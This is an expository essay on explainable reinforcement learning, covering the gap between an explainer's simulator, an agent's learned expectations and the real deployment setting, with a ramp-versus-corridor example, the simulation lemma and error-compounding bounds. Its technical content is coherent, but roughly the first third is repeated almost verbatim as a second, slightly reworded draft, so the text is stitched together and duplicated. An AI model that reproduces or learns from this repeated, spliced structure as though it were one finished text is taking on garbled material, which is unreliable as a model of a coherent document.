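# When the simulator used to explain an agent differs from the world it acts in

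## What a lookahead explanation claims, and about which world

Explainable reinforcement learning is the part of AI research that tries to explain to people why a learning agent (such as a robot, a driving system, or a program that controls a network) does what it does. Some of its methods explain an action by describing the future it leads to. For example, an explanation might be that a robot turned left because that way it reaches the charger with battery to spare. To get that future, researchers usually run the agent forward in a simulator, or in a model of the environment that a neural network has learned from data. But the agent works on a real floor or road, which no simulator matches exactly. An explanation of this kind can therefore be right about the agent and wrong about the world, or the reverse.

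### Policies, returns and rollouts

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for problems in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment's state is everything about it that affects what happens next, such as where a robot stands, how fast it is moving, and whether the floor ahead is wet. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, as when a camera doesn't show the water. The agent chooses an action from what it observes using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and the loop starts again.

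After each action comes a reward, a number that designers set high for what they want and low for what they don't. The agent's objective is the return, which adds up all rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's examples, a reward of 1 discounted at γ = 0.99 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains a little by being quick. The discount also determines how far ahead the return effectively reaches. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, the horizon is about 2 seconds. Events a minute away hardly affect that return, so an explanation that focused on them would miss the reason for the action.

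The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents learn an estimate of Q and take the action with the highest estimate. For such an agent, "why this action and not that one?" is a question about the difference between two Q values.

One way to estimate Q is to try the action many times and average the returns. Each try is a rollout, which is one run of a policy from a starting state, in a simulator or in reality. Real rollouts take time and sometimes damage hardware, so most rollouts are simulated. A simulator approximates both the sensors and the rule by which one state follows another. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) say in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that perfect simulators don't exist. A world model does a similar job, but it is a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what follows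 from a state and an action. This narrow sense of the term is the one that matters for explaining actions, though Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people also apply it to video generators and even to policies, which can hold knowledge of the environment implicitly.

### Explaining an action by its future

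A lookahead explanation accounts for an action by the future it is expected to bring, whereas a feature-based explanation identifies the parts of the current input that most influenced the choice. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) describes a video-streaming controller that picks medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although the recent history of the connection looks much the same in both. A standard feature-based tool produced the same top features for both choices: recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the buffer. The predicted consequences differed, however, because high quality would have led to stalling in only one of the states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such "expected outcomes" as a separate category of explanation.

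van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, lay out one way to build such an explanation. Start from the current state and simulate the agent's policy for some number of steps. Translate the simulated states into terms a person can follow, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". Do the same for the course of action that the questioner had in mind, and report the consequences in which the two runs differ. The simulation needs a transition model, and where none is available, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate one in addition to the agent. This is convenient, but it means that the model behind the explanation may have nothing to do with the experience from which the agent learned.

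### The simulator, the expectation and the real setting

The explainer's simulator, the deployment environment and the agent's expectation are separate things, and any two of them can differ. The simulator is the model of the environment, hand-built or learned, that produces the explanation. The deployment environment is the real setting in which the policy acts. The agent's expectation is the future on which its learned values are based.

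An agent can have an "expectation" without picturing anything. Its Q estimate is a number computed from the outcomes that followed the action during training, weighted according to the learning algorithm. If slips were rare in training, the estimate for a slippery route will be high. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes this expectation from the result of running the agent forward. It lists reasons the two diverge, including chance in the environment, differences between the training and test environments, and systematic bias in the learning method. It also proves that where several policies are equally good, no method can recover the expected future from the values alone, since different futures can add up to the same value.

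*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it stays within a bounded distance of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. These results give some reason to treat the agent's expectation as real, and as something researchers could extract and compare. But they apply only to the environment where the agent meets the performance bound. If a robot has shown its competence only in a simulator, the theorems guarantee that it has a good model of the simulator, but not that it has a good model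 of the building.

### Two standards of correctness

An explanation can be faithful to the agent but inaccurate about the environment, or the reverse. Its fidelity to the agent is how correctly it reports what the agent does and has learned to expect. Its accuracy about the environment is how correctly it reports what will happen, or would have happened, where the agent acts.

An explanation can be faithful to an agent without being accurate about the world. Suppose a robot arm learned to stack boxes in a simulator where boxes never slide. It lets go of each box early, and the explanation is that the box will stay put and the arm will save half a second. The explanation is faithful because the arm's values are based on exactly that future, but it is inaccurate because the box slides off when the arm stacks real cardboard.

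An experiment by Yau and colleagues gives an example of accuracy without fidelity. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. When the dealer shows a 5 and the player holds 7, simulating the game forward gives an accurate forecast of what follows if the agent draws a card. But the agent's learned expectation contains too many hands that go over 21, so it stops drawing cards too early. Someone who saw only the accurate forecast would not know why the agent plays so cautiously.

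*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, separates "explanation accuracy" (whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its output) from "decision accuracy" (whether the output was right). Explanation accuracy is close to fidelity. A lookahead explanation also makes factual claims about the environment, and neither term quite covers their accuracy. For example, a robot may choose the best route because of a mistaken forecast. If its explanation reports that forecast faithfully, the decision and the account of the process are both right, but the forecast is still wrong.

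The usual fidelity tests don't detect this. As *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. A large drop shows that the explanation fits the agent in the test environment, but it is no evidence about any other environment.

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on the question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* about explanations that assign importance to input features. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's actual model, and in their test on loan data, attributions that stuck to the model helped hypothetical applicants lower their predicted risk of default much faster. A cancer biologist cares far more about the genes than about the particular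 model. In a test with a simulated drug response, attributions that followed correlations in the data recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response. The parallel for agents is fairly direct. An engineer debugging a policy needs fidelity, while a building manager deciding whether the robot may use the ramp needs accuracy.

### A ramp and a corridor

Take that robot. It can reach its destination by a ramp, which brings a reward of 10, or −20 if the robot slips. Or it can take a corridor, which brings a certain 7. The trip is short, so γ can be 1. If the robot slips on a fraction p of its runs up the ramp, then

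Q(ramp) = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Q(corridor) = 7

The two are equal when p is 10%. Below that rate the ramp is the better choice, and above it the corridor is.

Suppose the robot learned in a simulator with a slip rate of 5%, while the real rate in the building is 15%. In the simulator the ramp is worth 8.5 and the corridor 7, so the robot learns to take the ramp. An engineer asks why and gets an answer from the same simulator, "It takes the ramp because the ramp is worth more." This is true of the agent, since those values produced its choice, but false of the building, where the ramp is worth 5.5 and the corridor 7. It is unclear from the explanation which world is meant, and I expect most listeners would think of the building.

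## What a lookahead explanation claims, and about which world

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to explain why a learning agent, such as a robot, a driving system or a program that controls a network, acts as it does. Some of its methods explain an action by describing the future it leads to. For example, an explanation might say that a robot turned left because that way it reaches the charger with battery to spare. Researchers usually predict this future by running the agent in a simulator, or in a model of the environment that a neural network has learned from data. But the agent acts in the real world, which no simulator matches exactly. The explanation can therefore be right about the agent and wrong about the world, or the reverse.

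### Policies, returns and rollouts

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for problems in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is in some state, which is everything about it that affects what happens next. For a robot, this includes where it stands, how fast it is moving and whether the floor ahead is wet. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state (a camera may not show the water). The agent then uses its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network, to choose an action based on what it observes. The environment moves to a new state and the loop starts again.

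After each action comes a reward, a number that designers set high for what they want and low for what they don't. The agent's objective is the return, which adds up all rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

By Murphy's numbers, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains a little by being quick. The discount also determines how far ahead the return effectively reaches. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, the horizon is about 2 seconds. Events a minute away barely affect that return, so an explanation that focused on them would miss the reason for the action.

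The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many agents learn an estimate of Q and take the action with the highest estimate. For such an agent, "why this action and not that one?" is a question about the difference between two Q values.

One way to estimate Q is to try the action many times and average the returns. Each try is a rollout, which is one run of a policy from a starting state, in a simulator or in reality. Real rollouts take time and sometimes damage hardware, so researchers often use simulation. A simulator approximates the sensors and the rule by which one state follows another. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states that perfect simulators don't exist. A world model does a similar job, but it learns from recorded experience to predict what follows from a state and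 an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people also apply it to video generators and even to policies, which can hold knowledge of the environment implicitly. Only the narrower, predictive sense matters for explaining actions.

### Explaining an action by its future

A lookahead explanation accounts for an action by the future it is expected to bring, whereas a feature-based explanation points to the parts of the present input that most influenced the choice. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) describes a controller for streaming video that picks medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although the recent history of the connection looks much the same in both. A standard feature-based tool listed recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the buffer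 as the top features for both choices. The predicted consequences did distinguish the two states, because high quality would have led to stalling in only one of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such "expected outcomes" as a separate category of explanation.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, lay out one way to build such an explanation. Start from the current state and simulate the agent's policy for some number of steps. Translate the simulated states into terms a person can follow, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". Do the same for the course of action that the questioner had in mind, and report the consequences in which the two runs differ. The simulation needs a transition model, and where none is available, van der Waa and colleagues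 suggest training a separate one in addition to the agent. This is convenient, but it means that the model behind the explanation may have nothing to do with the experience from which the agent learned.

### The simulator, the expectation and the real setting

There are three things to distinguish, and any two of them may disagree. The explainer's simulator is the model of the environment, hand-built or learned, used to produce the explanation. The deployment environment is the real setting in which the policy acts. The agent's expectation is the future on which its learned values are based.

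An agent can have an "expectation" without picturing anything. Its Q estimate is a number based on the outcomes that followed the action during training, weighted according to the learning algorithm. If slips were rare in training, the number for a slippery route will be high. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) distinguish this expectation from the result of running the agent forward. They list reasons why the two diverge, including chance in the environment, differences between the training and test environments, and systematic bias in the learning method. They also prove that when several policies are equally good, no method can recover the expected future from the values alone, because different futures can add up to the same number.

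*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent stays within a bounded distance of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. This gives some reason to treat a very capable agent's expectation as a real thing that researchers could extract and compare. But the theorems cover only the environment where the agent meets the bound. If a robot has shown its competence only in a simulator, they guarantee that it has a good model of the simulator, but not of the building it acts in.

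### Two standards of correctness

Fidelity to the agent is how correctly an explanation reports what the agent does and what it has learned to expect. Accuracy about the environment is how correctly it reports what will happen, or would have happened, in the world where the agent acts. An explanation can be faithful to the agent but inaccurate about the environment, or the reverse.

An explanation can be faithful to an agent without being accurate about the world. Suppose a robot arm learned to stack boxes in a simulator where boxes never slide. It lets go of each box early, and the explanation is that the box will stay put and the arm will save half a second. This faithfully describes the future on which the arm's values are based, but it is inaccurate because a real cardboard box slides off.

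An experiment by Yau and colleagues shows how an explanation can have accuracy without fidelity. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. When the dealer shows a 5 and the player holds 7, for example, simulating the game forward gives a sound forecast of what follows if this agent draws a card. But the agent's learned expectation contains too many hands that go over 21, so it stops drawing cards too early. Someone who saw only the correct forecast would not know why the agent plays so cautiously.

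*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, separates "explanation accuracy" (whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its output) from "decision accuracy" (whether the output was right). Explanation accuracy is close to fidelity. A lookahead explanation also makes claims about the environment, and neither term quite covers whether those claims are true. For example, a robot may choose the best route based on a mistaken forecast. Its decision is then right, and the explanation may correctly describe how it was made, even though the forecast is wrong.

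The usual fidelity tests don't detect this. As *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. A large drop shows only that the explanation fits the agent in the environment where the test ran.

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on the question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached the same conclusion about explanations that assign importance to input features. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's actual model, and in their test on loan data, attributions that were faithful to the model helped hypothetical applicants lower their predicted risk of default much faster. A cancer biologist wants to know about the genes and has little interest in the particular model.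 In a test with a simulated drug response, attributions that followed correlations in the data recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response. This applies fairly directly to agents. An engineer debugging a policy needs fidelity, while a building manager deciding whether a robot may use the ramp needs accuracy.

### A ramp and a corridor

Take that robot. It can reach its destination by a ramp, which brings a reward of 10, or −20 if the robot slips. Or it can take a corridor, which brings a certain 7. The trip is short, so γ can be 1. If the robot slips on a fraction p of its runs up the ramp, then

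Q(ramp) = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Q(corridor) = 7

The two are equal when p is 10%. Below that rate the ramp is the better choice, and above it the corridor is.

Suppose the robot learned in a simulator with a slip rate of 5%, while the real rate in the building is 15%. In the simulator the ramp is worth 8.5 and the corridor 7, so the robot learns to take the ramp. An engineer asks for an explanation and gets one generated from the same simulator: "It takes the ramp because the ramp is worth more." The sentence is true as a report about the agent, since those two values did produce the choice. It is false about the building, where the ramp is worth 5.5, which is 1.5 less than the corridor. The sentence doesn't specify in which world the ramp is worth more, and most listeners will probably think of the building.

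Suppose the engineers measure the real slip rate and correct the explainer's simulator to 15%, but do not retrain the robot. The new explanation is accurate about the building, where the ramp is worth 5.5 and the corridor 7, but it is less faithful to the robot because it no longer explains why the robot takes the ramp. The choice looks like a malfunction, although it is correct under the outdated values the robot learned. To be both accurate and faithful, the explanation must state that the robot learned a value of 8.5 for the ramp and that the ramp is worth 5.5 in this building.

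| Slip rate behind the agent's values | Slip rate in the explainer's simulator | Slip rate in the building | Resulting explanation | Faithful to the agent? | Accurate about the building? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Ramp pays more (8.5 to 7) | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | Ramp pays more (8.5 to 7) | Yes | No |
| 5% | 15% | 15% | Ramp pays less (5.5 to 7) | No | Yes |
| 15% | 5% | 15% | Ramp pays more (8.5 to 7) | No | No |

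The size of the simulator's error matters less here than whether it changes which route is better. If the slip rate is 5% in the simulator and 9% in the building, the forecast for the ramp is 1.2 too high, but the ramp is still the better route (7.3 to 7). If the rates are 9% and 11%, the forecast is only 0.6 too high, but the ramp is now the worse route (6.7 to 7). (Such errors can accumulate over many steps, and there is theory on how far.) The outcomes behind a value also can't be recovered from the value alone. An agent that slipped on 15% of its training runs, and got 0 for a slip instead of −20, would also have learned 8.5 for the ramp.

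### Forecasts, contrasts and counterfactuals

A lookahead explanation may contain any of three kinds of claim:

- A forecast is a statement of what will follow from the action: up the ramp, the robot will earn 8.5 on average.
- A contrastive claim is a statement that one action leads to a better or different future than another: the ramp pays more than the corridor.
- An individual counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in this very episode, under the same hidden conditions, had the agent acted otherwise: on this trip, with the floor as it was, the robot would have slipped on the ramp.

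Published explanations mix forecasts with contrastive claims. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer questions about a controller, has an example with a system of tanks. To explain what the controller is trying to achieve, it forecasts that the error in one tank's level will shrink fastest and that the others will then come into balance. To explain why the controller doesn't hold two inputs at fixed values for a while, it simulates that alternative and makes the contrastive claim that the levels would oscillate slowly and the reward would be much worse.

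A simulator error affects the three kinds of claim differently. With a real slip rate of 9%, as above, the forecast was wrong but the contrastive claim still held. An individual counterfactual is even harder to get right, because the slip rate doesn't determine whether the ramp was wet at that moment, and even a simulator with all the right rates may lack that information.

Errors in contrastive claims can also go unnoticed, because these claims concern an action that the agent did not take. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between two environments, which they call the reality gap, from the difference in how a given policy performs in them. Engineers usually want to shrink the second, the sim-to-real gap in performance. If a robot always takes the corridor and earns 7 in both the simulator and the building, its sim-to-real gap is zero. But the simulator's value for the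 ramp is 3 too high, and its ranking of the two routes is backwards. Nobody would discover this from the robot's record. In the monograph *Physical AI* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory writes that replaying one simulated state under different actions is useful for diagnosing failures, but that the findings "concern the model" until someone has checked the simulator against measurements.

### Where the mismatch comes from

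The slip rate stands in for a long list of ways in which a simulator and a real setting can differ:

- Physics: most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify contact and friction, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, and values such as mass and friction are hard to measure in the first place.
- Sensing: a simulated robot may know exactly where an object is, while a real one has to work from cameras with calibration errors, changing light and blocked views. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, puts this among its four main gaps.
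- Delays: simulated motors mostly respond at once, but real ones lag, and real networks lose messages.
- Other agents' behaviour: simulated people tend to follow preset patterns. Yau and colleagues note that training and test environments differ especially often when several agents share them, because the others can change what they do.
- Missing events: real robots often have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that the simulator lacks. World models have a related weakness. Demonstrations seldom include failures, so a world model that learned from them tends to predict that actions succeed, as *Physical AI* points out. That is an awkward property in a tool for explaining why one action is better than another.
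- Changes after deployment: parts wear, motors heat up and batteries age, so an explanation that was accurate in the first week may be false a year later.

*Physical AI* includes one more mismatch, in which the simulator's test for success is wrong. A simulated robot may get full credit for pushing a part to the right depth, although the same part would not hold in a real fixture. The explanation "this way the part will be in place" is then false on the workbench, even if every predicted motion is correct.

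## Theory: how far a simulator's error can distort the predicted future

The robot's trip up the ramp ends after one step, so a wrong slip rate can distort its value only once. Most agents act for hundreds of steps, and a small error at each step can move the simulated future further and further from the real one. The simulation lemma, a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on the resulting error in the predicted return.

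### Total variation

The lemma measures the difference between two environments by total variation distance. After an action, the simulator and the real environment each give a probability to every possible next state. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two environments have no outcome in common. On the ramp, the simulated and real slip rates (5% and 15%) differ by 0.10, and so do the chances of not slipping, so the distance is half of 0.20, or 0.10.

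Total variation also limits the error in an average. Suppose the best outcome is worth B more than the worst, and the total variation is ε. Changing one set of probabilities into the other then means moving a share ε of the probability between outcomes. In the worst case, all of it moves from the best outcome to the worst, and the average falls by εB. The ramp has only two outcomes, worth 10 and −20, so B is 30 and the limit is 0.10 × 30 = 3, which is exactly how much the simulator overvalues the ramp.

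### The simulation lemma

Take one policy and run it in two environments with the same states, actions and rewards, where every reward lies between 0 and R. Suppose the total variation between their transition probabilities is at most ε for every state and action. Then, from any starting state, the policy's values in the two environments differ by at most

γεR / (1 − γ)²

In the proof, V(s) is the policy's value from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) is its value in the simulator. E is an average over real next states s′, and Ê is an average over simulated ones.

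1. A value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. So V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] and V̂(s) = r(s) + γÊ[V̂(s′)].
2. Subtract the second equation from the first. The rewards cancel. Adding and subtracting γÊ[V(s′)] splits what remains into two parts: V(s) − V̂(s) = γ(E[V(s′)] − Ê[V(s′)]) + γÊ[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
3. The first part is the damage from wrong probabilities at this step. No value can exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ), so by the rule for averages this part is at most γεR/(1 − γ).
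4. The second part is the error from all later steps. If D is the largest difference between V and V̂ at any state, this part is at most γD.
5. Together, D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD. Solving for D gives the lemma.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong step can change the predicted total reward, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong. Doubling the error per step doubles the bound, but doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. If the simulator's rewards are also wrong by up to δ, for example because its test for success is faulty, the bound grows by δ/(1 − γ).

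The original lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who wanted to know how often an agent must try each action in a state before its own estimates are good enough to plan with. They limited the error in each single transition probability, and the accuracy they needed grew with the number of states. Modern versions limit the total error at each state, so the number of states drops out. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give such a version and its proof. (They use the full sum of differences, without halving it, so their ε is twice the one here.)

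### What the bound comes to in numbers

Suppose R is 1 and the simulator is wrong by 1% at each step. With γ = 0.9, the lemma bounds the error at 0.9 for a value that can be at most 10, which is tolerable. With γ = 0.99, it bounds the error at 99 for a value that can be at most 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Part of the problem lies in the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, it counts another 1% of the probability as going wrong at every step, even though some of that probability went wrong earlier and can't do so twice. They track how much the two environments still agree. After t steps the real and simulated distributions over states overlap by at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks toward 0 but never below it. With rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to a smaller bound:

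1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma (ε = 0.01) | Bound by Lobel and Parr (ε = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this second bound, so it can't be tightened without assuming more about the environment. In one environment, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, there is a chance ε at each step of dropping into a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the discounted value is 100 in the first environment and about 50 in the second. A robot with a 1% chance per step of an unrecoverable fall, and a simulator without falls, would fit this description quite well.

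The overlap also matters for explanations that describe a sequence of events instead of reporting a value. If the simulated and real runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, the chance that they have diverged is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, after 50 steps, and about 63% after 100. If an explanation gives a 90% chance that the robot will reach the charger within 50 steps, the 1% error rate guarantees only that the real chance is above 50%.

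Researchers see this decline in practice. *Imagine to Act* (2026) tests a world model that generates the next screen of an app after each tap or swipe. A quality score for the generated screens fell from 70.71 after one step to 48.84 after ten.

### When a contrastive claim keeps its sign

A contrastive claim depends on the difference between two values, and each value has its own error. Let a be the action the agent took and b the alternative. Suppose the simulator's value for a is off by at most E₁ and its value for b by at most E₂. In the worst case, the simulator overvalues a by all of E₁ and undervalues b by all of E₂, so

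real gap ≥ predicted gap − (E₁ + E₂)

The claim that a is better is therefore safe only if the predicted gap is larger than the combined error of both branches. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) proves a closely related condition for AI agents that choose which of several candidate programs to run. If each predicted score is off by at most some amount, the program with the highest predicted score is the best one as long as the true scores of the top two programs differ by more than twice that amount.

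The simulation lemma can be used to calculate E₁ and E₂, since its bound holds for any first action. With a 1% error per step and γ = 0.9, the predicted gap between the two actions must exceed 1.8 on a scale that runs to 10. With the same error and γ = 0.99, the gap must exceed 198 on a scale that runs to 100, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr's bound lowers this threshold to 99.5, which hardly any pair of actions will reach.

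In the ramp example, the simulator overvalues the ramp by 3 and is right about the corridor, so the combined error is 3. The predicted gap is only 1.5, so the claim that the ramp is better isn't safe, and it is false. The condition can also show that a claim is safe. Each percentage point of error in the slip rate changes the ramp's value by 0.3, so an error below five points is too small to reverse a gap of 1.5. If engineers know that the simulated 5% is right to within three points, they can be confident that the ramp is better.

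A claim that fails the test may still be true. The condition adds the two errors because a bound gives their maximum size but not their direction. If the simulator also overvalued the corridor by 3, the two errors would cancel and the difference between the forecasts would be correct.

### Why the real error is often much smaller

The lemma assumes that every error is as large as allowed and that all of them push the value the same way, both of which are unlikely. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states that the difference in value equals γ/(1 − γ) times an average of signed one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. Because the errors are signed, they can cancel. Suppose the simulator has a slip rate of 10% on every trip, while the real rate is 5% on dry days and 15% on wet days, and half the days are wet. The simulator's slip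 rate is wrong every day, but its average value for the ramp, 7, is correct. Cancellation helps less with explanations than with planning, because an explanation is usually about one action on one day, and on a wet day the ramp is worth 5.5.

Errors can also cancel between the two branches of a contrast. One way to encourage this is to give both branches the same random events, such as the same gusts of wind. Then the branches differ only because of the action. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, prove that a world model can be wrong about how often random events occur and still give exact answers about what another action would have changed, provided that the model is right about everything else and that the random events can be worked out from what happened. (The answers are exact for one causal account of the environment, and other accounts may fit the same data.)

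In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much error cancels in practice. They tested four types of world model on four simulated tasks: pushing an object, moving between two rooms, reaching with an arm and handling a cube. For each task, they ran 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states, restoring the simulator to exactly the same state before each sequence. They then split each model's squared error into a part shared by all 300 sequences and a part that varied with the actions. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller, action-dependent part ranked the sequences better than correcting only the shared part.

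Shared errors can also do harm. In a separate experiment with another model, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. These models score a future by its squared distance from a goal, and a shared shift can change which action scores best. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two actions really lead to 1 and −2. The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the first action is better. If the model shifts both predictions up by 2, the predictions become 3 and 0, with squared distances of 9 and 0, and the second action looks better.

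Errors also stay small when the dynamics are stable. Suppose a small difference in the current state becomes L times as large one step later, and the simulator adds a new error of 1 cm at each step. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a robot that keeps steering back to the middle of a corridor, the total error never exceeds 10 cm. If L is 1, the error is 1 m after 100 steps. If L is 1.1, it is more than 11 m after 50 steps, and after 100 it would exceed a kilometre. The policy also affects L, because in a closed loop it reacts to the wrong simulated state with an action it would not have taken in reality. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for smooth environments without randomness that accounts for both the dynamics and the policy. The bound applies only if the discount factor is small enough to outweigh their combined growth.

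Estimates of L can be far too high. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied models that predict how the state of a network of connected parts changes. Across seven kinds of network, the estimated worst-case growth factor ranged from about 9 to 225 per step, but the typical measured error hardly grew between steps 4 and 32. Five of the 21 runs did diverge, including all three on one kind of network. None diverged on the kind with the factor of 225, so in this experiment the worst-case factor was a poor guide even to which forecasts would fail.

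Lastly, errors in states the agent never reaches have no effect. If a robot stays upstairs, the simulator can be completely wrong about the basement. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. This version is useful for forecasting what the agent will do, but less useful for contrastive claims, because the alternative action may lead straight to states the agent normally avoids.

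*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested world models trained on data from agents acting at random. In models without layer normalisation, a standard step that keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, the prediction error exploded when the simulated agent took more skilled actions, but not when it also acted at random. Across all training data, errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups without layer normalisation, and adding it prevented this. How fast a world model's errors compound therefore depends on its design and on whether the actions resemble those in its training data, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

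### Policies that seek out errors

Even if the lemma is too cautious, a low average error does not show that a simulator is good enough. The lemma requires the largest error at any state, while engineers usually measure the average error on recorded data. An agent that learned in the simulator will visit different states from those in the data. It will head for states where the simulated reward is high, and some of those rewards are high only because the simulator is wrong.

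Even a simulator with no bias can overestimate the value of the route an agent chooses. Suppose there are 100 routes, each really worth 7, and the simulator's error for each route is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. The average error is about zero, but the route with the highest simulated value will be valued at about 9.9. If the agent picks that route, its forecast will be almost 3 too high, and an explanation that compares it with a typical route will show a large advantage that doesn't exist.

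*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) turns this into a method for finding errors by giving an agent a reward at each step equal to the simulator's prediction error there. The simulator's error about any policy is at most the largest total reward this agent can collect, multiplied by a constant that depends on how smoothly values change between states. It also makes sense to use this agent to collect data, since it goes where the simulator is worst.

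They compared this method with a standard one on four control tasks. For each task, they built a simulator with each method, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested the policy in the original environment. Policies trained in the standard simulators failed on three of the four tasks, while those trained in simulators built from error-seeking data came close to the best possible performance on all four. The original environments were themselves physics simulations, so this tested the learned models against their source, not against the physical world. In another experiment, on a pendulum, the new method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error from 0.178 to 0.081 in the regions where the motion is most sensitive, so choosing a simulator by average error alone would have been a mistake.

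A lookahead explanation from the simulator in which the agent learned repeats the errors that made the action look good. A separately built simulator has errors too, but the agent did not choose its actions to exploit them, so that simulator is more likely to expose a bad choice.

Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice their bound. As in a contrast, the factor of two arises because the simulator's estimate may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

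### Does better prediction mean better choices?

The theory gives several reasons to doubt that next-step prediction accuracy, which developers often use to judge a world model, is enough. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which a model that fits its data as well as it can always leads to the worse choice. Option 1 succeeds 80% of the time and option 2 succeeds 30% of the time. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, which are "yes" 10% of the time for option 1 and 90% for option 2. The model has only one probability per option to describe all eleven results. The best fit is about 0.16 for option 1 and 0.85 for option 2, so the model predicts that option 2 will succeed more often. Real models are much more flexible, but they too learn from data in which most details are irrelevant to the decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the total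 prediction error of a family of models fixed while moving the error between details that mattered for the decision and details that didn't. Planning quality varied with the error in the details that mattered.

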